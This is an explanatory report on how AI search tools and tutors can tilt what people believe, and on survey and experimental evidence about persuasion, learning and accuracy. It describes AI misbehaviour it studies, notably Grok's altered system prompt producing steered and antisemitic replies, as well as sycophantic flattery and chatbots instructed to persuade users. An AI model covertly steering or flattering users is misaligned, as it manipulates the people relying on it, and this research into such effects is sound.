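# How AI search and AI tutors affect what people believe, and whether their values should be audited

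## How do AI search tools and tutors produce an answer, and where do values enter?

An AI search tool is any tool that answers a query with generated text. Examples include the AI summaries that now appear at the top of many search results pages, such as Google's AI Overviews, and chatbots that can look things up before they reply, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. An AI tutor is a chatbot set up to teach, usually a general-purpose model with extra instructions and some course material. All of these tools use large language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next.

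AI search tools and tutors have taken over part of the work of search engines, reference books, newspapers and teachers. Many of the questions people ask them have right answers, such as the date of a registration deadline. But people also ask about contested issues, where an answer can favour one side even if every sentence in it is accurate. Here, a system's values are the stable preferences that show in what it includes, stresses, recommends or refuses. A system can have values in this sense without believing anything. A slant is a consistent tendency for its answers to favour one side.

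In February 2021, the Congressional Budget Office, the US Congress's forecasting agency, estimated that raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour by 2025 would reduce the number of people in poverty by about 900,000 and the number of people in work by about 1.4 million. An honest writer can report both numbers and still sway the reader by leading with one of them, or by noting that economists dispute the jobs figure without commenting on the poverty figure. Similar choices are made at six places between a user's question and an AI's reply, though not always by a particular person.

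### From training text to final wording

A developer begins by collecting text such as web pages, books, news archives, forums and code. Engineers discard much of it, using filters for spam, duplication and quality, and set how heavily each kind of source counts. But the remaining documents were written by millions of people, most of whom did not have a chatbot in mind. If most of those documents discuss the minimum wage in terms of families' living costs, the model learns to associate the two and will tend to mention living costs even when the question is neutral. From a collection heavy in small-business newsletters, the model would learn other associations, even if neither collection contained a false statement.

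After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not yet answer questions reliably, so developers train it further, in a stage called post-training. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid raters compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred answers. Some developers have another model compare the answers using a written list of principles. Human raters follow the developer's guidelines, but they also bring their own sense of what makes an answer about wages fair. A rater who thinks a good answer should acknowledge people on low pay will favour one that does, and over many thousands of comparisons, a mild preference like this can become a consistent pattern in the model's answers.

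Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that political bias enters at this stage, not only from the training text, and that this is almost inevitable. Developers train models to be harmless and honest. In practice, harmlessness means rules against hate speech, harassment and exclusion, which overlap with progressive ethics. Honesty means following the best evidence or the expert consensus, which puts the model at odds with parts of the right on climate and vaccines. Loyalty, authority and sanctity, which matter more to conservatives, have no comparable place in the guidelines.

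Hagendorff's piece comments on other people's studies, many of which he calls methodologically poor, and its conclusion goes further than its premises support. Training a model to avoid harm does not determine its position on the minimum wage, because low pay and losing a job are both harms and the training does not specify which to mention first. If the model leans one way, the lean comes from how raters and guideline writers weighed the two harms, and they could have weighed them differently. Meta evidently agrees. In a statement that Hagendorff quotes, the company conceded that leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics and said that it aimed to remove bias from its Llama models. Hagendorff thinks such efforts work against the purpose of the training, but he and Meta agree that a developer's training choices can change the lean.

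Once the model is in service, the operator adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation and normally hidden from the user. The operator may be the developer, or a school or software firm that rents the model. The prompt sets the length and tone of replies and the model's role, and often how it handles politics. The same model will answer a question about the minimum wage differently if the prompt says "Give a short, direct answer" than if it says "set out the main positions", and the short answer may include only one of the Budget Office's two numbers. A tutor's prompt may restrict it to the course material, in which case its answers will reflect any slant in that material.

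Because the system prompt is part of the product, a test that bypasses the product can give misleading results. Researchers often send their questions through an application programming interface (API), which lets software reach the model without the app's own instructions and some of its tools. In the autumn of 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI search products on election questions and found that Claude gave wrong or outdated information in about a third of its answers on voting. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), Anthropic objected that part of the research had used the API, so some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. The testers replied that they had compared the API with the web version in a separate study and found similar results. That study was internal, so outsiders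 have to rely on one side's account or the other's.

For questions that call for fresh material, the next step is retrieval, in which the software turns the user's question into search queries, fetches documents, and passes extracts to the model along with the question. The wording of the queries affects what comes back, so "minimum wage job losses" and "minimum wage poverty" return different documents. The choice of source also matters. In Washington, the Economic Policy Institute is close to the unions and favours a higher minimum wage, while the Employment Policies Institute is close to business and opposes one. Either could supply accurate figures, but an answer that drew on only one of them would lean towards that institute's side even if it contained no errors.

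An AI search tool's sources depend partly on the search engine's ranking, the developer's rules about which sites to favour, and publishers, some of whom block AI crawlers. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), Rafael Batista, a fellow at Johns Hopkins University, points out that companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources, which makes it hard to know what biases shape the answers. OpenAI referred the reporters to a page that describes how it monitors bias to keep ChatGPT politically neutral.

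The supply of documents can also be uneven without anyone choosing to make it so. Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter whom NPR followed, asked ChatGPT about immigration in his state's Senate race. ChatGPT listed Senator Shelley Moore Capito's positions, down to a named act of Congress. For her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, it noted that less detailed material was publicly available and that it had therefore avoided assigning her generic party positions. That was scrupulous, but it still left Johnson with a record for one candidate and almost nothing for the other. Hostile actors can also exploit what researchers call data voids, topics on which hardly any authoritative material exists, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) has demonstrated how they influence chatbots by targeting them.

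Personalisation changes the answer according to what the system has stored or inferred about the user. Someone who once asked for help with a café's payroll might get more about labour costs than someone who asked how to claim unpaid overtime. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) tested whether this happens with politics. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent the same questions through each person's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

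With memory on, the answers moved slightly towards the participant's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. An answer with memory was at least a point closer to the user's party 19% of the time and at least a point further away 14% of the time, so for any single user, chance variation is much larger than the effect. The results are preliminary, and the shift among Republicans is not statistically clear on its own. For Democratic users, switching memory on cut the share of answers that named the Republican candidate first from 56% to 48%, a sign of the effect that does not depend on the AI judges, whose use a sceptic might question. The researchers found no substantial change in tone or in the leanings of the sites cited. As far as they could tell, the answers differed in what they emphasised.

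What users disclose in the conversation seems to matter much more. In October 2026 Yale researchers observed about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least weekly as they asked four systems election questions. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*, an Arabic news report on the study, gives the results. When people asked for a candidate without describing their views, only Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, named one with any regularity, in 14% of such conversations. After people described their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. Princeton CITP, by contrast, counted only 2 outright recommendations in 576 answers to questions asking for voting advice, probably because its questions were fixed and mentioned at most one priority, whereas the Yale participants could talk at length. Matching voters to candidates on the voters' own criteria is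 not necessarily biased, and this phase of the Yale work did not measure bias. But the model's follow-up questions affect which views users mention, and those views affect the recommendation.

Values can also enter through an answer's wording, though nobody chooses it in the ordinary sense. The model produces its sentences piece by piece, with an element of chance, so asking the same question twice can yield two different answers. In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), a reporter asked Claude about a campaign finance measure on the California ballot. Claude gave plenty of useful information, but its summary presented the measure as giving candidates more funding choices. The reporter, who had covered the topic for years, would have said it was really about the influence of big money in politics. Neither version is clearly false, but each favors one side,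 and there may be no one-line summary that both sides would accept.

Layout, like wording, can influence how users read an answer. Shir Weinbrand, a doctoral researcher at Queensland University of Technology, analysed more than 17,000 Google results pages from political and news searches in Australia between April and June 2025. ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) reports that Google showed long, structured AI Overviews for queries about political issues, often without prominent source links beside the explanations, and leaner ones for political news. For some politicians and sensitive topics, Google displayed only a notice that no overview was available. The notice gave no reason, so users could not tell whether reliable information was scarce, a technical fault had occurred or Google had chosen to avoid the subject.

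### Links, textbooks and teachers

A page of ranked links is not neutral either, because its order comes from a formula that the search company keeps secret. But the selection is still partly visible. Someone who searches for the minimum wage sees a union-backed institute, a chamber of commerce and a newspaper, each under its own name, and has to reconcile what they say. An AI summary has already reconciled the sources and blended them into one narrative.

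A textbook also offers one narrative, but it has a named author and a fixed text, so a parent or a rival economist can object to a passage that everyone else can read. A chatbot generates each answer once, for one reader, which leaves critics no shared text to examine. Teachers have opinions too, but their pupils get to know them, and the teacher in the next classroom has different ones. That variety is lost when one supplier's model answers questions for much of a country. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 44% of US adults said in February 2026 that they used ChatGPT. A ministry that bought one AI tutor for all its schools would concentrate use further.

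Different users get different text, but the same model, with whatever tendency it has, produces all of it. A tendency shows only when someone compares many answers, which ordinary users don't do.

One advantage of chatbots over print is that readers can ask follow-up questions. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter based on surveys in 45 markets, found that this was the most common thing people did with chatbots for news (42% of users), and that a third had asked one to assess how reliable a source was. A reader who suspects that an answer on wages leaned one way can ask for the best case against it and get one in seconds. But the reader has to suspect the slant first, and both answers come from the same supplier.

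### Slant that nobody chose and slant that somebody did

Most of the slants described so far can arise without anyone intending them. Latent bias is slant that appears when the user asks a neutral question and nobody has instructed the system to take a side. Prompted bias is slant produced by an explicit instruction from a user, an operator or the developer. Slant can be deliberate even without such an instruction. A developer who wanted a model biased against the minimum wage could say so in the system prompt, which would produce prompted bias, or could choose training documents and rating guidelines to that end. In the second case, a user who asked a neutral question could not distinguish the result from latent bias. A system told to persuade is different from both, because a slanted system may not try to change anyone's mind.

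Answers alone seldom reveal intent. The documented cases of deliberate steering therefore rest on other evidence, mainly system prompts, company statements and laws.

The best-known examples of values entering through a system prompt involve Grok, xAI's chatbot. In February 2025 users got Grok to display its system prompt and found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without approval, and the company withdrew it. On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to X posts about unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised closer monitoring and began publishing its prompts.

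Because the prompt was now public, the next change was easy to see. In early July 2025 a new line told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims so long as they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. xAI apologised on 12 July and attributed the posts to an update in the code around the model, which for 16 hours had given it old instructions to be blunt and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. Unlike the February and May instructions, which covered particular topics, the July ones concerned Grok's manner, and xAI did not claim to have wanted what followed. In each case, a few lines of text changed the answers without any retraining. People noticed because the results were grotesque or because someone extracted the prompt. A less conspicuous instruction, such as one to lead with job losses whenever wages came up, would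 probably have gone unnoticed for a long time.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, require providers of services to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to generate content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) put questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused more often, and when they did answer, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effect of training on censored text. Users who are refused an answer at least know that something is missing.

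Values can also enter through state media in training data, which leave no such mark. Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda is Already Influencing Large Language Models*, found large quantities of material from China's propaganda apparatus in open Chinese-language training collections. Commercial models had memorised its distinctive phrases at higher rates than phrases from other documents. To test for cause and effect, the team trained an open model further on state media text, and its answers about Chinese leaders and institutions became more favourable. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers to questions in Chinese than to the same questions in English. These findings count against Hagendorff's view that political bias comes from post-training, since some of it can evidently come from the training text. They also make it harder to classify a slant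 as deliberate or accidental. The Chinese state meant to influence its readers, but presumably wasn't thinking of language models when it published most of this material. The developers who scraped it had no wish to promote the Chinese government, and passed the slant on to users without noticing.

### How many people get answers this way

Estimates of how many Americans turned to AI for information on the 2026 elections range from 8% to 40%, and much of the variation comes from differences in the questions asked. The low figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). Pew surveyed 5,273 adults between 12 and 18 October, and 8% said they were using chatbots to find information about the elections. Of those users, three quarters wanted to know where the candidates stood, and 40% had asked for suggestions on how to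 make their choices.

The high figure, 40%, is from the National Conference on Citizenship (NCoC) and the Carter Center, which counted everyone who had used AI for at least one election task. Lebanon24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية.. 36% استشاروه بشأن المرشحين*, an Arabic news report on that survey, adds that the share had risen from 28%, and that 25% had used chatbots to learn about candidates for Congress or governor. The narrower question explains the drop from 40% to 25%, but the remaining gap between 25% and Pew's 8% is harder to explain. A list of tasks may have helped people remember what they had done, and Pew's present-tense wording may have missed people who asked one thing in September and forgot about it.

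Estimates also depend partly on whether people set out to find political information. *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026) reports a survey of 2,954 Americans in October 2025. About two in ten had got political information from a chatbot in the past week, but only a third of those had used one for that purpose; the others came across politics while doing something else. The deliberate seekers are roughly 7% of adults, close to Pew's figure a year later. Questions with no time limit produce much higher figures. In Verasight's *Few Americans use large language models to get political information*, from September 2025, 53% said they never used these models to learn about politics, so 47% did so at least occasionally. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) put the share who never did so at about 56% in April 2026, which does not suggest a surge in use.

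The figures for news in general are lower and more consistent. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* found that in August 2025, 9% of US adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes and another 16% did so rarely. In February 2026, 13% told Gottfried and colleagues that they used chatbots for news. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) reports that the American share rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026. Across the countries the Reuters Institute surveys, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, though only 1% of people called AI their main source.

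These surveys all count people who go to a chatbot, but far more people see AI summaries while looking for something else. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15% of 1,892 registered voters polled in May 2026 were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, while 62% were likely to use Google Search. Six in ten US adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they read AI summaries in search results, and one in ten were not sure whether they did. Princeton CITP cites a figure of 65% for people who report seeing such summaries at least sometimes.

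How often those summaries concern politics depends on Google, which restricts AI Overviews on breaking news and shows a row of press stories instead. The Reuters Institute found that overviews were available for more contextual searches related to the news. In Weinbrand's Australian data, according to the ADM+S Centre, nearly half of political and news searches produced an overview, more than Google's public statements had led people to expect. The data are over a year old and come from one country, and the rate may well have changed since. If the pattern still holds, searches about long-running policy disputes, such as the minimum wage, are the kind that produce the fullest summaries, and people see them without having set out to ask an AI anything.

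## Does searching with AI change what people know and think?

Researchers tested whether search results could change people's minds years before search engines added AI summaries. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson asked Americans to choose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the rivals in Australia's 2010 election, whom most of them had barely heard of. Participants could spend up to 15 minutes reading about the two on a mock search engine. Each group got the same 30 real web pages in a different order. One group saw pages favouring Gillard first, another saw pages favouring Abbott first, and a control group saw the two sides alternate.

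After three small laboratory experiments, Epstein and Robertson repeated the test online with 2,100 people. The number who said they would vote for the candidate at the top of their search rankings rose by 37%. Epstein called shifts of 20% or more typical in *America's Digital Shield* (2023), his testimony to the US Senate, which reprints the paper.

The 37% is easy to misread. Among the 700 people whose results favoured Gillard, her support went from 317 to 489. Among the 700 whose results favoured Abbott, his went from 384 to 472. Epstein and Robertson added the two gains together and divided by the sum of the two starting figures. Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, objects that a real search engine could favour only one of the candidates, so this measure exaggerates how many voters it could sway. The control group also drifted towards Gillard, by about 6 percentage points. After allowing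 for that drift, each ranking moved 18 or 19 people in every hundred, about half the headline figure. (The 37% is closer to the change in the winning margin, where every vote that switches counts twice.)

That is still a large effect, but the participants were judging foreign politicians they had no reason to care about. Epstein and Robertson also ran the experiment in India during the 2014 election, with real voters and candidates they knew. Zweig calculates that the rankings there moved only 2% to 4% of participants, depending on the candidate. She also dismisses the often-quoted figure of 80%, which comes from a single subgroup, because anyone who examines enough subgroups will find a big shift in one of them by chance.

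The basic effect has held up in repeat experiments, though Epstein's own group ran many of them. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) found a shift of 39% on the same measure. A later replication, *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, repeats the claim that people who notice the bias shift even further towards it. In the 2015 data, that claim is based on 120 people, and the uncertainty is too wide to support it. Still, noticing the bias did not clearly protect anyone.

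In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein's group put an answer box above biased search results, roughly where Google now puts its AI summaries. The shift was 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The box had little left to add because the results below it were already biased. A summary might matter more on a page with balanced links.

### One-sided summaries on a balanced page

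Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. In April 2025 they recruited 2,004 US adults and showed each one a mock results page about one of four disputed health topics: raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic listed the same 12 results in random order, four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. About a fifth of the participants saw only this list. The rest also saw a 100-word AI summary, either at the top of the page or in the middle. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model since replaced, write the summaries from the same 12 results and told it to stress only the benefits or only the harms.

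The control group could therefore read everything in the summaries elsewhere on the page, but the summaries still changed people's opinions. On a six-point scale, people who saw a benefits summary rated the product or practice 0.38 points more favourably than the control group, and people who saw a harms summary rated it 0.40 points less favourably. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the average person who saw a benefits summary was at about the 60th percentile of the control group in favourability.

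The table gives the shift towards the summary's side, in standard deviations, compared with seeing no summary.

| Outcome | Benefits summary | Harms summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intention to use it | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.21 |
| Views on a related policy | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.23 |

Only the harms summaries clearly changed people's intentions and their views on policy, such as whether to restrict sales of raw milk. This may not mean that warnings persuade better than recommendations. When Xu and colleagues directly compared the two kinds of summary, the difference in their effects on policy views was not statistically significant, so the gap in the table may be partly due to chance.

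Having a summary on the page mattered more than where it appeared. A summary at the top moved attitudes slightly more than one in the middle, by 0.17 standard deviations for harms and 0.10 for benefits, but only the difference for harms was statistically clear. Placement had no detectable effect on intentions or policy views.

Benefits summaries had more effect on people who were less familiar with the topic. For at least some outcomes, both kinds of summary had more effect on people who trusted AI. This is plausible, but the researchers asked about familiarity only after participants had seen the page, and reading a confident summary may change how familiar a topic feels.

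A mock page lets researchers keep everything else the same, so they can attribute the shift to the summary. But the participants were not really searching. They had not chosen the question and could not click on anything, and the links had invented web addresses. Half of them finished the study in under five minutes, and they gave their opinions straight after seeing the page, so the results do not show whether the shift lasted until the next day. Someone actually deciding whether to give raw milk to a child might read more of the page and rely less on the summary. Someone who just wants a quick answer might read only the summary, and the effect could then be larger than in the experiment.

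The biggest limitation is that the researchers deliberately created the slant by telling GPT-4o to leave out one side. Some pages also contained false claims, which the researchers corrected afterwards. So Xu and colleagues show how far a thoroughly one-sided summary can move people, but not how often Google's summaries are one-sided or how one-sided they are. A mildly slanted summary would presumably have less effect.

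### Flattery, detail and confidence

A chatbot's tone may influence people separately from any bias in the information it gives. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (preprint, August 2026) separated the two in an experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. Many Americans know little about this system. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive information for or against it, delivered either neutrally or with a lot of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A Syracuse University web page with the same four conditions, apparently built for this experiment, lets people talk to a "Policy Assistant" for three to five exchanges.

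The biased information had a strong effect on attitudes, according to the preprint, and sycophancy had a smaller effect of its own. People who had already come across ranked-choice voting changed their attitudes less in response to both, which fits the Indian result in the search-order experiments and partly fits what Xu and colleagues found about familiarity. But people who trusted AI more were less susceptible to the biased content, the opposite of what Xu and colleagues found, while people who thought of machines as objective were more susceptible. Perhaps "trust in AI" means something different to people who use it a lot and have seen it make mistakes. Until this is resolved, it would be unwise to use a survey question about trust to predict who is most at risk. The experiment also has the same limitation as the mock pages, because its slant was deliberate.

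Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, studied how detailed an AI answer is and how confident it sounds, two features that any answer has, whatever its politics. They asked 304 Americans to judge factual claims and matters of opinion on a slider from 0 to 100, then showed them an AI answer and let them move the slider. The detailed answers had more facts, statistics and named sources. The unconfident ones used words like "might" and "possibly", and the most confident ones used words like "clearly" and "proven".

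Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident answers also shifted people along the scale but made fewer of them change sides. Most people would regard a detailed, measured answer with named sources as a good one, but if such an answer is slanted, those qualities will make the slant more persuasive. Participants also quite often moved away from the AI's position, in many cases because they had misread which side it was on, so some readers may miss a subtle slant.

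### What people learn

All these experiments measured whether people moved towards a particular side. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested whether people who research politics with a chatbot end up knowing less than people who use a search engine. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports the trials, which involved 2,858 people in the UK.

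In the main comparison, 1,147 people rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. The true statements came from reports by think tanks with different political leanings. Each person then researched two of the four topics with either an ordinary chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or a search engine, and rated the statements again. The two topics they had not researched served as a control.

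People came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, to about the same extent with either tool. The UK AI Security Institute says chatbots left people "better informed, not worse". Chatbot users also took a little less time, 17.9 minutes on average compared with 19.8 for users of the other tool.

The data from Luettgau and colleagues don't show that chatbots work as well as search. In their statistical model, researching a topic widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02, but its 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences of less than 0.05 in either direction as negligible. To show that the tools are equivalent, the whole interval would have to fit inside that range. Instead, the interval contains the range, which the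 researchers wrongly cite as support for their conclusion. The difference between chatbots and search could still be as large as a third of the benefit of doing any research in one direction, or half of it in the other.

In a separate trial, 1,711 people used GPT-4o with its default instructions, with instructions to support whatever the user already believed, or with instructions to argue for a side chosen at random. The instructions made no detectable difference to how well people told true statements from false ones. Telling the model to argue for a side may still have changed what people believed, as a good deal of other research would suggest. The reported comparison averages over people who heard arguments for opposite sides, so shifts in opposite directions could have largely cancelled out.

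The trials also differ from present-day products. Many of the chatbots tested could not search the web, whereas today's usually can. Search engines now put AI summaries above their links, so a comparison between "AI" and "search" would be hard to repeat. One of the paper's authors works at Anthropic, though the pattern was the same for all three companies' models.

Two other studies had similar results. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey ran two nationally representative US experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety, in which people used ChatGPT, Google or no help. People who used ChatGPT learned more than those with no help and about as much as those who used Google. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot that drew on the state's official voter guide to the November 2024 ballot measures, while others used an ordinary digital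 version of the guide. The chatbot group answered in-depth questions better and was less overconfident. BallotBot is a favourable case because its designers had already chosen its source of information.

In *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, Kokil Jaidka and Shaz Furniturewala sent more than 80,000 political queries about 11 countries to Google News and to a news search tool based on GPT-4o, collecting 592,008 articles. The GPT-4o tool returned less relevant articles and more from controversial sources, although its results were slightly less partisan according to an earlier version of the paper, *The News with ChatGPT*. In an experiment with 922 people in the US and India, those who received the GPT-4o material reported learning more but were worse at recognising misinformation, especially if they used a chatbot. Women and non-binary participants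 gained more knowledge than men but also lost more accuracy.

This study is weak evidence that ChatGPT makes people feel better informed while making them easier to fool, though that would be a serious problem if it did. Jaidka and Furniturewala explain in their supplement that the chatbot ran on Meta's Llama 3.1, not GPT-4o, and that they told it to guide people through a set of news articles without answering the questions directly. "GPT-4o" refers to how the articles were found, a step they reconstructed with a commercial news database because OpenAI offered no way to automate ChatGPT's web search. About 95% of the Indian participants had a master's degree or a doctorate, so they were not typical voters.

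The supplement does show how much retrieval matters. For about 80 US queries, Jaidka and Furniturewala kept GPT-4o but changed the search service behind it. With the news database, 72% of the articles came from left-leaning outlets and 22% from right-leaning ones. With Microsoft's Bing, 35% came from left-leaning outlets and 57% from right-leaning ones. The sample is small, but changing the search service reversed the political balance of the articles the model received, and a user of the finished product would have had no way to tell.

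### How often AI search is wrong

The experiments on learning are reassuring only if chatbots are usually accurate. The largest test of their accuracy on news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025 by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers collected that May and June from the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was seriously flawed in 31%, for instance because a cited article did not support the claim, and 20% had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated facts. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly in sourcing.

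An answer could be correct but badly sourced and still count toward the 45%, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly half of all answers were false, though it is often quoted that way. One in five answers had a major accuracy problem, which is still a lot. The companies have since replaced all these models, and no one has repeated the test on the same scale with the newer ones.

Newer tests focus on elections. States United's *AI and Elections* reports on 402 answers to voters' questions in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, collected in January and February 2026. The researchers used a free ChatGPT account, Google's AI in a private browsing session, and Google's AI through an account with a history of reading sites sceptical of elections. In every condition, the systems were inconsistent about where they sent voters for information. Innovating for the Public Good found errors in Claude's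 answers on voting in the autumn of 2026, which suggests that the problem persists in newer models. Neither test is directly comparable with the EBU's, because the questions and standards were different.

The UK trials found that people learned from AI tools, even though other tests found that these tools make many mistakes. The choice of questions probably explains part of this difference. The UK trials asked about long-running policy disputes, which are covered extensively in training data. The EBU asked about recent news, and the election tests asked about rules and deadlines that vary by state and change from year to year. Errors are more likely on those topics, and a wrong registration deadline does more harm than a vague account of immigration policy. Another part of the explanation is that the accuracy tests graded only the AI's answers, not what people would have concluded from skimming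 three links, which may also have been wrong.

Users are not good judges of how accurate chatbots are. In a survey by Luettgau and colleagues just after the UK election of July 2024, 87% of the people who had used chatbots for political information thought it was accurate. They may have been right about most of it, but someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer is poorly equipped to recognize a wrong one.

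### Better informed and tilted at the same time

Suppose someone who knows nothing about the debate over raising the US minimum wage reads an AI summary that gives the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of job losses but omits its estimate of the fall in poverty. They would now do better in a quiz on the subject, but they would also have one reason to oppose the increase and none to support it. If the summary had given only the poverty estimate, their quiz score would have risen by the same amount and their opinion would probably have moved the other way.

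A knowledge test counts the true statements a person accepts and the false ones they reject. A person's opinion, however, depends on which considerations come to mind and how much weight they give each, and a selection of true facts can change both. So the finding that people learn about as much from chatbots as from search engines is not evidence that chatbots are free of slant, and a shift in attitudes like the one Xu and colleagues found does not show that anyone has been misinformed.

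Luettgau and colleagues measured both knowledge and views. On the topics people had researched, their knowledge improved, and their views moved towards progressive statements and away from conservative ones. The shift in views was 0.23 in the statistical model, almost as large as the 0.26 gain in knowledge. Search engine users moved about as far as chatbot users.

That is not necessarily a tilt. People should change their minds when they learn something, and two of the four topics were climate change and Covid-19, where, as Hagendorff points out, accepting the expert consensus tends to mean disagreeing with parts of the right. The material people found may also have leaned left, whichever tool they used. The trial cannot separate these explanations. The similarity between the groups suggests that the chatbots did not add much slant of their own, but the interval for the difference between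 the groups, from −0.12 to 0.16, is again too wide to rule out that they did.

A shift counts as a tilt if it depends on which true facts a person saw, and would shrink or reverse if they saw the rest. Detecting one therefore requires a comparison with people who have seen a fair selection of facts from both sides. Xu and colleagues had a control group close to this, which saw a balanced list of results, but the summaries they tested were written to be one-sided. The UK trials tested ordinary chatbots, but compared them with ordinary search, which may itself be slanted. None of these experiments placed a summary generated without instructions to take a side above a balanced page of results, then measured both what people knew and what they thought.

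## How far can a conversation with an AI change someone's mind?

Unlike a page of search results, a chatbot can answer objections. To find out how much influence this gives it, researchers have mostly told a language model to argue for one side and measured how much people's opinions changed. An ordinary AI search tool or tutor has no such instruction, so these experiments show what a conversation can do when someone deliberately uses it to persuade.

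Most of the experiments follow the same steps. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns them to a persuasive conversation about the statement or to a control group, which typically chats with an AI about something neutral. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. The persuasion effect is the gap between the two groups' average final ratings. An effect of 10 points on a 100-point scale is a shift in the average rating and doesn't show how many people changed sides.

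Without a control group, studies would often overestimate how far a conversation changes people's minds, because people who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, even if nothing has happened in between.

Randomly assigning people to chatbots can show the effect of being given a particular chatbot, but not which part of the conversation caused that effect, because participants write some of the conversation themselves. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, illustrate this with a chatbot told to be rude. A therapist soon calms it down, while an internet troll trades insults with it, so two people in the same group have very different conversations.

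### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest set of experiments is in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. The experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and included 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes, and the average persuasion effect was 9.4 points.

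Hackenburg's team found that a conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved people about 10 points, while a 200-word message from the same model moved them about 7. The advantage of conversation was 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Some of it may be due to quantity, since nine minutes of chat usually contains more argument than 200 words. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg's team had a very large sample, which makes a difference of 3 points easier to detect.

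Larger models were more persuasive, but ten times more computing power in training went with a gain of only 1.6 points. How a developer refined a model after its initial training could matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's opinions 3.5 points more than its August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. OpenAI presumably wasn't trying to make the newer version better at changing political opinions.

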